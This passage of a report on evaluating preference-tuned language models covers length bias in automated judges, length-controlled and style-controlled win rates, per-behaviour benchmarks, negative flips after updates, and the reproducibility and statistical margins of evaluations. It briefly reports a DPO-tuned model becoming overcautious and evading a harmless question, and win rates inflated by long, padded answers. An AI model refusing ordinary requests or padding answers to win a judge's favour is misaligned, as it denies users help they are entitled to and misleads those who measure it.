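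Their correction starts from a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the new model's answer:

P(new model wins) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(L) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

The logistic function, also used in the Bradley-Terry formula, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the difference in general strength between the new model m and the baseline b. In the second term, L is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words matter much more than the next few hundred. The third term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline, since a new model may do relatively well on the hard ones.

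Calculating the length-controlled win rate takes three steps. First, a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulty γ of each prompt. Second, a separate regression for each model estimates its strength, its length effect and its sensitivity to difficulty. Because these regressions are separate, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. Third, the length term is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all 805 prompts.

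Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is slightly weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.2), its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. Ignoring the difficulty term, the regression predicts that the new model wins with probability logistic(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. Without the length term, the predicted probability is logistic(−0.2), or 45%.

On real data the correction largely worked as intended. GPT-4 Turbo's scores became 41.9% for concise answers, 50% for ordinary ones and 51.6% for detailed ones. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was just short of conventional statistical significance. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose twenty places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the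 judge's bias towards long answers.

### Length or information

A longer answer may win because it contains more of what the user needs, but the regression treats length as a nuisance. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from content. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measure it as entropy, which is roughly how much of the text can't be predicted from the rest.

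They tested the idea by prompting GPT-4 to answer in different ways and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer but added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of loosely related detail also lost to the ordinary ones, as did illogical or toxic answers with about as much information. When the prompts changed only the amount of detail requested, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Together with the failed attempt to sway a judge with references, these results suggest that judges reward detail that looks relevant rather than length itself.

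Hu and colleagues used this finding to write a short prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-4's raw win rate from 50% to 70%, with no training at all. They also asked people to compare several kinds of answer with the baseline's:

| GPT-4's answers | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
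| Written with the special prompt | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate is closer to people's choices in every row. Hu et al. count this against length control, but the two figures measure different things. People chose between answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled figure removes the effect of length, so it should differ from people's choices whenever length matters to them. A developer who wants to predict what users will choose has reason to look at the raw figure. The length-controlled figure is more useful for learning whether a training method did more than make answers longer, though it also removes credit for information that needed the extra space.

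As an alternative, Hu et al. propose comparing answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each new answer with a baseline from the same band. The judge's win rates then came within about a point of human judges' win rates. They applied this method to TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which made its answers around 40% longer. DPO raised the smallest model's win rate by 4.7 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 3.2 points with matched lengths. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when lengths were matched, but the ordinary AlpacaEval figures overstated it.

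### Where length control fails

The length-controlled win rate can still change without any improvement in the model. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 to obey word limits and then varied the limit. The same model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That six-point difference is several times larger than the gains that some of the 2026 papers report for new training methods.

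The same paper argues that many prompts have no correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for three sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. The paper proposes putting a word limit in the prompt and counting any answer that exceeds it as a loss, so that padding can only hurt. This makes the test fairer, but it also tests whether a model can keep to a word limit. A version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of prompts.

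Length-corrected win rates can also be manipulated deliberately. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and of similar length. Most of the resulting answers were useless, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. A naive correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of length. The published method therefore penalises large values of φ, the weight given to length, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

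To estimate what would happen at equal length, a regression needs some pairs of answers of similar length, a requirement statisticians call positivity, or overlap. If a new model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, tanh(L) is close to 1 on every prompt. The length term is then almost constant, and the regression cannot separate its effect from the model's general strength. Because the penalty discourages large length effects, much of length's contribution will probably be counted as strength, and readers cannot tell from the published score that this has happened.

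D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 with twenty combinations of data and method. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports how each changed answer length and length-controlled win rate. With one combination, answers grew by an average of 10,001 characters, from a baseline average of about 2,000, and the win rate rose by 1.9 points. With another, they grew by 12,669 characters and the win rate fell by 22.3 points. The first model may have improved, but its results were mixed on MixEval-Hard, the paper's main test, which uses questions with known answers. Its best version scored 6.5 points below the original model in one edition of the test and 1.7 points above it in another. Averages this large may also come from a minority of answers that ran on without stopping. Either way, the length correction has little evidence in such cases about how the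 models would compare at equal lengths.

### Style control in the public arena

Dubois et al. point out that the same regression could correct for other features, such as lists. Arena does this with votes by people. Its style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for the differences between two answers in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold type:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ (a − b) + c₁ × length + c₂ × headings + c₃ × lists + c₄ × bold type ]

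Here a and b are the two models' strengths, as before, and each of the other terms is a difference between the answers. The leaderboard fits the strengths and the style effects c to the votes together, then ranks the models by strength alone. The style effects are the same for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's length effect, which is specific to each model. Each model is also compared with many others, some wordier and some terser, which makes overlap less of a problem than with a single baseline.

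The objection about useful length applies to style control too. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but style control gives a model no credit for them beyond what its strength score already includes. It also corrects only for features a program can count, such as headings, and not for a friendly or flattering tone. Tone had the largest effect in the experiment with altered answers.

### Judges in 2026

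Nearly all the judges in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models might be harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave old and new judges the same twelve tests of bias, such as whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. It counted how many verdicts in 100 changed, beyond the number expected by chance. The average across the tests was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7. If a bias means a shift of at least ten verdicts in 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased in five tests, GPT-4o in two and the median 2026 judge in three. On these tests, judges improved after GPT-3.5 Turbo but have not clearly improved since GPT-4o.

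*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The model's susceptibility averaged about 10% across twelve kinds of bias, but ranged from under 2% to 22% depending on the kind. A judge's reliability therefore depends on which irrelevant features differ between the two answers.

Current judges are much better at recognising a right answer when that is their only task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 made no errors on a set of true-or-false judgements with the standard prompt, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made one. With a long version of the prompt, GPT-5.5 made five errors and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 44, which reduced its accuracy to 82%. Besides recognising an error, a preference judge must decide how much it counts against an answer that is otherwise fuller or friendlier.

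The older results are still relevant because AlpacaEval keeps its judge fixed to make new scores comparable with old ones. A method published in 2026 can therefore gain or lose points because of the preferences of a judge three years older than the method.

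## Tuned models re-tested behaviour by behaviour and prompt by prompt

If automated judges' ratings depend more on style than on accuracy, preference tuning could raise a model's win rate while making it worse in ways the ratings don't capture. The direct way to check is to test the model on questions with known answers before and after tuning, and to record the results for each behaviour separately. Feuer and colleagues did this on a large scale in the same paper as the experiments with altered answers.

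### SOS-Bench

Their collection, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing benchmarks into a set of 152,380 test items and reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. World knowledge has 22,550 items, more than half of them from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and law. Instruction following has only 740 items. Safety has 129,090, including attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, questions that test for social bias, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

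Feuer and colleagues started with three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different collection of sample answers (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat). They then applied DPO to each, using about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Starting model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
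| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, but it answered about 400 fewer world knowledge questions correctly. Its safety score rose by five points.

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. The 95% margins are 0.5 points either way for each world knowledge score, about 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety. A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, so the margins for the changes are roughly 0.7, 5 and 0.4 points. Given these margins, all three models lost world knowledge and none clearly changed in instruction following. Magpie's safety gain is far outside the margin, UltraChat's is slightly outside it, and Tulu's is at the edge. The margins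 cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of questions, and a second training run on the same data might give somewhat different scores.

The UltraChat row is also less reliable than the others, because the paper reports the same model twice with different results. In a separate comparison of tuning methods, the model's safety score after DPO is 46.8 instead of 48.5, which turns a small gain into a loss of 1.1 points. The starting Arena-Hard score there is 4.4 instead of 9.2, which doubles the gain. Both versions show the loss of world knowledge.

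That comparison covers five tuning methods applied to the UltraChat model. A developer who chose by Arena-Hard score would pick IPO, a variant of DPO, which scored 15.7 but had the lowest scores of the five for world knowledge (21.3) and instruction following (38.6). ORPO, which mixes preference tuning with further training on sample answers, did best on both (23.6 and 42.9), but its safety score fell from 47.9 to 43.1. No method matched the starting model on all three measures.

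Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference tuning trades world knowledge for safety and better instruction following. Their data support the claim that knowledge is lost, but only one of the three models became clearly safer, and the changes in instruction following could all be due to chance. They also tuned only small models with a single preference dataset.

The safety score combines very different behaviours. Nearly half its items come from the test of social bias. One smaller benchmark tests hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model can improve on it just by losing knowledge. Magpie's gain of 5.0 might come from less biased answers, more refusals or both.

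### Is world knowledge a measure of honesty?

Feuer and colleagues use their three scores as proxies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a popular summary of what an aligned model should be. They define one model as more honest than another if and only if it does significantly better on world knowledge. They argue that a model cannot tell the truth if it does not know it.

That argument makes knowledge a condition for telling the truth, but a model can know the truth and not tell it. It might answer every accounting exam question correctly and still praise a user's hopeless business plan. Admitting that it does not know an answer is honest, but most knowledge tests mark the admission as wrong. The world knowledge score also includes programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. A model can get worse at all of these without becoming less honest, and where a test accepts only an exact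 match, it can lose marks just by wording an answer differently.

Another experiment with DPO shows knowledge and truthfulness moving in opposite directions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, tuned a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on six standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 61.0 | 55.5 |
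| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 62.5 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.9 | 5.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| Average | 60.5 | 58.6 |

The tuned model scored lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but much higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular falsehoods. TruthfulQA is not a complete test of honesty, but it is closer to one than a mathematics exam. A benchmark average can also hide as much as a win rate can. In the table, the average fell by only 1.9 points, while TruthfulQA rose by 17 and school mathematics fell by 34.

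### Five behaviours under five methods

A win rate can be split by behaviour if the judge considers one quality at a time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, split win rates this way for several methods, all applied to the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 2023. The methods were DPO, ORPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The paper also tested "best of 16", which leaves the model unchanged but has it write 16 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

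The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared each answer with a reference answer on factuality, conciseness, safety and proactivity. A proactive answer to a harmful request goes beyond refusing by explaining the consequences or suggesting something better. The score is the share of answers at least as good as the reference. Janiak and colleagues measured diversity without a judge, by calculating how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed.

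The table shows results for the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and 700 harmful prompts from another dataset. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.5 | 48.7 | 60.2 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
| Best of 16 | 62.6 | 33.5 | 68.9 | 20.2 | 52.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 86.2 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 91.7 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
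| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 80.3 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 22.7 | 55.9 |

DPO produced the safest and most proactive model, but its conciseness score fell by almost half. PPO made answers more concise and slightly less factual. Someone building a voice assistant might prefer PPO, and someone worried about harmful requests might prefer DPO.

DPO's gain in factuality and the loss of world knowledge in SOS-Bench do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as accuracy and completeness together, so a longer answer can score higher without containing fewer errors. They also used a judge to score answers, while SOS-Bench checked them against known answers.

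Much of the rise in safety from 60 to 92 may come from the new data rather than from DPO, because the starting model had seen no safety examples and the preference data included about 10,800. The methods can still be compared with one another, since they all used the same data, but their ranking changed with a second model. With Llama, DPO gave harmful help on 11% of the prompts in this set and KTO on 29%. With Qwen2, a newer model from Alibaba, DPO did so on 42% and KTO on 17%.

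The judge is more reliable for some behaviours than others. In a check against three human annotators, it gave the same verdict on 98% of answers for safety, 85% for proactivity, 78% for factuality and 63% for conciseness. The only possible verdicts were "worse than the reference" and "at least as good", so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Small differences in conciseness therefore mean little. DPO's 23-point drop in conciseness is more believable, especially as Janiak and colleagues also noticed that its answers tended to be long.

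### When the measures agree

Separate tests sometimes confirm an improvement. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to solve reasoning problems in a formal language that a program can check. Applying DPO after ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy, consistency over repeated attempts and the share of answers that passed verification. The paper also compares results on each problem before and after DPO. The smallest model solved 7,213 problems in at least one attempt both before and after, another 25 only after, and 8 only before. The largest model solved 7 more problems after DPO and could still solve every problem it had solved before.

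*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports AlpacaEval win rates next to accuracy on general benchmarks. The two can peak at different points in training, so the paper gives each method's win rate when its accuracy was highest and its accuracy when its win rate was highest. Each pair of figures therefore comes from a single version of the model. The paper's own method, MMPO, raised a very small model's win rate from 47.7% after one pass through the training data to 67.3% after five. The paper reports little loss of general ability in this model or in two others of up to a billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, MMPO's win rate was 63.4% and DPO's best was 64.5%.

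Across a wider range of models, preference scores partly agree with scores on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests that the two kinds of benchmark measure different, though overlapping, qualities.

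### Counting the answers that break

A score for a single behaviour is still an average over many prompts, and it can rise while particular answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

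Researchers call this a negative flip: a prompt that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 750 after it. Two very different updates fit these totals:

| | Update C | Update D |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 700 | 550 |
| Wrong before, right after (repaired) | 50 | 200 |
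| Right before, wrong after (broken) | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong before and after | 250 | 100 |

Updates C and D both raise accuracy by five points. People who relied on the old model's correct answers wouldn't notice a problem with Update C, but Update D breaks more than one in five of those answers. Accuracy alone shows only that an update broke between 0 and 250 answers.

Papers divide the number of broken answers by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as a share of all test items, which is 15% for Update D. Sheng and Lu divide only by the items that the old model got right, which gives 150 / 700, or 21%. The first figure is the share of all test items whose answers broke, and the second is the risk that a previously correct answer broke. Readers cannot compare rates from two papers without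 checking which total each one used.

Yan and colleagues also propose a relative rate, which divides the number of flips by the number expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. In the example, the old model got 70% of the items right and the new one gets 25% wrong, so unrelated mistakes would produce flips on about 17.5% of all items. Update D produces flips on 15%, or 86% of that number. The two models therefore succeed on the same items only slightly more often than they would by chance.

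Flips occur even without a deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, trained on the same pictures from different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences were evenly split between gains and losses, replacing one copy with the other would turn about 5% of answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy. A paper that reports negative flips from a new training method should ideally also report how many come from repeating the old one.

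### Many flips behind a small gain

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) looked for negative flips in small language models. They trained successive versions of several open models on the same task and compared each version's answers with its predecessor's. These updates changed the underlying model, so they involve much more than preference tuning. The final column below divides the same flips by the old model's correct answers.

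| Test and update | Accuracy | Broken, share of all items | Broken, share of items previously right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| GSM8K, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
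| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

In the first row, accuracy barely changed, even though the update turned about one answer in ten from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Echterhoff and colleagues found that updates with smaller overall gains generally had more negative flips.

Part of this pattern arises because an update cannot break an answer that was already wrong. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so its successor has the lowest flip rate on that test as a share of all items. But the successor broke 59% of the answers Phi 1 had got right, the highest share in the table. The Llama update on HellaSwag is better evidence because it broke more answers than either Phi update by both measures.

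Some of these flips can be avoided. Echterhoff and colleagues gave the new models extra training, using the old model as a guide wherever the model in training predicted the wrong next word. For Llama on HellaSwag, this reduced the flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of all items. Accuracy also rose to 79.5%, which accounts for some of the reduction, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to get an item wrong that the old model got right.

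Measuring flips is harder when there is no single correct answer. On a summarisation test scored by how many words a summary shares with a reference, the Llama update lowered the scores of 49% of summaries, although the average rose from 32.1 to 32.3. The 49% includes every drop, even one caused by swapping a word for a synonym.

### Flips and noise

Some apparent flips are just a model answering differently on a second try. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%. Cacioli then applied a test from clinical psychology that checks whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. By this test, accuracy reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably fell on 10.3%.

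A change counted as reliable if the model got at least two more or two fewer answers right in ten attempts, which is a low threshold. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten attempts will often differ by that much through luck. But most of the changes remain under a stricter rule, with about 300 of the 2,000 questions shifting by at least four answers in ten.

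Most studies of negative flips run each model only once per question, usually with randomness switched off. When Cacioli did this with the two Llama models, 329 questions appeared to flip, but the repeated runs did not confirm 83 of them. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that changed in the repeated runs. A single run may therefore give a rough idea of how many answers changed, but it is a poor guide to which ones.

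Cacioli's breakdown by subject is more useful to someone choosing a model. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. In a second pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, performance fell in law, although chance could explain the total number of questions on which Qwen's answers got worse.

### Answers that preference tuning breaks

Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to preference tuning. One of their examples is the question "What are the toughest questions in the world?" The model listed some before tuning but avoided a direct answer afterwards, because it had become too cautious about anything that sounded sensitive.

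Their definition of a negative flip is broader than the others because it includes every prompt on which an evaluator prefers the starting model's answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. The negative flip rate is therefore the share of losses in an ordinary win-rate comparison. It is still worth reporting separately, because readers can't work out the number of losses from a win rate that counts ties as half a win. A win rate of 60% can mean 60 wins and 40 losses per hundred prompts, or 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses.

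For the Mistral model tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, the results depended heavily on the evaluator:

| Evaluator | Tuned model better | Tuned model worse | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 37.6% | 24.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.4% | 39.9% | 47.8% |
| Reward model | 39.9% | 55.9% | 42.0% |

One evaluator found a clear improvement and another a clear decline. All three preferred the old answer on at least 24% of prompts.

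The damage to mathematical ability is much more certain, because those answers are either right or wrong. GSM8K accuracy fell from 39.9% to 5.5%, so DPO must have turned at least 34% of all the answers from right to wrong, or at least 86% of those that had been right.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that flips may come from too much training on examples the model already handled well. When used with DPO, their remedy, FlipGuard, checks during training whether the model has become less likely than its starting version to write the better answer in a pair. If it has, an extra term in the objective pushes that probability back up. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this reduced losses from 24.1% to 20.6% and raised wins from 37.6% to 43.8%. GSM8K accuracy was 24.7%, far better than with plain DPO but still well below the starting model's. In this case, a higher win rate did accompany better results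 on separate tests.

### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could tell in advance which answers an update was likely to break, they could have a person check those answers or send the prompts back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on six updates of small open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming problems. Some signs came from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much less likely the old model was than the new model to write the new model's answer.

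They scored each sign by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The old model's lack of confidence in an answer predicted fairly well whether an update would break it on MMLU-Pro, scoring between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five updates between models of similar ability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored between 0.44 and 0.64, little better than guessing.

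The new model's confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparisons between the versions helped most often with programming and harder mathematics, but the best sign for those tasks changed from one update to the next. Combining several signs rarely helped.

These scores also depend on already knowing which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the scores for the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence probably identifies wrong answers in general, including those that both models get wrong, so it is much less useful for finding the ones the update broke.

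Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model. In one mathematics test this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it also replaced correct new answers with wrong old ones. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval (about three of its 164 problems). Sheng and Lu had also chosen the warning sign after seeing the results. For now, to find out which answers an update has broken, developers have to run both models on the same questions and compare the results one by one.

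## Whether reported preference gains can be reproduced

Researchers can check a published win rate in three ways. They can repeat the comparison to see whether they get the same number. They can retrain the new method and the methods it was compared with, tune them all with equal care, and see whether the new one still wins. They can also check whether retraining changes the same behaviours, for example whether the model again becomes more likely to refuse. The last check is impossible if the original paper reports only a win rate.

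### Repeating evaluations by people

ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat earlier human evaluations of language systems, had trouble finding any to repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search. The team found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading publications and excluded unsuitable ones, including any that needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% gave enough information for others to repeat the experiment. It was unclear in 59 papers how many people had taken part, and in 37 what kind of people they were.

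The team wrote to every paper's authors and received replies about 39% of the 116 papers. Many of those who replied could not help, usually because they had since left a graduate position and had not kept the files. The team obtained full details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%. They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, so they now planned to standardise and correct each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

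Results from the later repeats range from full agreement to almost none. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, counted how many pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the original study:

| What raters judged | How they answered | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Which paraphrase kept the meaning better | Choice between two | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
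| How informative a summary was | Best and worst of four | 6 of 6 |
| How readable a question and its answer were | 1 to 5 | 3 of 3 |
| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 0 to 100 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether a definition contained an error | Yes or no | 1 of 3 |
| Which summary was better overall | Choice between two | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |

The experiment on definitions had only two raters. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. The new pair found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the very large difference between the systems disappeared.

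Scores can also shift without changing the ranking, as when the readability scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale but the three systems stayed in the same order. Belz and colleagues measure such shifts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. By this standard, 8 of the 26 sets of experiments from 2023 to 2025 were good, 13 were medium and 5 were poor.

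The coefficient averaged about 16 when raters compared outputs with one another and 23 when they scored each output separately, which favours win rates. Experiments with more raters also tended to be more reproducible. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

A weakness specific to comparisons is that the result can depend on how often raters declare a tie. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser tried to repeat a comparison of how fluently several systems continued a text, and could not reproduce the original results. Their raters were more inclined than the original ones to choose one of the two answers over a tie. Suppose the original raters give a new model 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win. If a second group never declares a tie and splits those 40 prompts two to one in the new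 model's favour, the win rate rises to 67%, even though both groups prefer the new model two to one when they pick a winner.

### Sampling error

Even perfectly consistent raters would produce a different win rate on a different sample of prompts. For a win rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At a win rate of 50%, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A test with 50 prompts, which a small team might use with human raters, has a margin of about 14 points. AlpacaEval's actual margin is somewhat narrower, because its judge gives probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses.

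A margin describes the uncertainty in a result that someone already has. Before running a test, researchers can calculate its power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, they need

n = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 785 prompts.

AlpacaEval has just enough prompts to detect a true win rate of 55%. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin over 50%, so detecting a win rate of 52.5% takes about 3,100 prompts and detecting one of 51% takes nearly 20,000.

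Papers often compare two new methods through a common baseline, and the margin of error for the difference between them then depends on how similarly the two models score across prompts. Suppose each wins about 25% of 805 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. If one model's wins are unrelated to the other's, the margin is about 4.2 points. In practice, both will probably do well on the prompts where GPT-4 Turbo did badly. A paired standard error accounts for this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every prompt and measuring how much those differences vary. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 3.0 points, which is still more than five times the 0.55-point lead one of the 2026 methods had over DPO.

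Accounting for clustering usually widens the margin of error. Arena-Hard, for example, has two judgments on each of its 500 prompts. Treating them as 1,000 independent results gives a margin of 3.1 points at a 50% win rate. If the two judgments on a prompt always agree, the second adds no information and the true margin is 4.4 points. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating the prompt, not the judgment, as the independent unit. The same problem arises when a model answers each question several times. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites an earlier finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones papers usually report.

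### Ranking many models at once

*evalci* is a software library that calculates these margins and tests from item-level results. In July 2026, Chandrahas demonstrated it by re-analysing a published table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. With a 5% threshold for each, a few could look significant by luck even if all nine models were equally good.

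Holm's correction guards against this. It sorts the comparisons from the strongest evidence to the weakest, then multiplies the first p-value by 36, the second by 35, and so on down to 1. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it. After this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant:

| Models | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |
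| Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 points |

All three have a corrected p-value of 0.065, just above the 5% threshold, and each would have passed without the correction. Chandrahas also had only the average scores, so could not run a paired test, which would probably have been more sensitive. The count of three is therefore best read as an upper limit.

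These are accuracy scores for older models, but differences in win rate are, if anything, harder to establish, because AlpacaEval has only 805 questions and the MMLU test has 14,042. If the same nine accuracies had been measured on 805 questions, only the two largest gaps between neighbouring scores, 5.7 and 6.2 points, would be significant, even before correction.

### Training the same model twice

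All of these margins show how much results could vary with different prompts, assuming the models stay the same. A claim about a training method also has to hold when someone trains the model again. Each training run begins from a seed, a number that determines the run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

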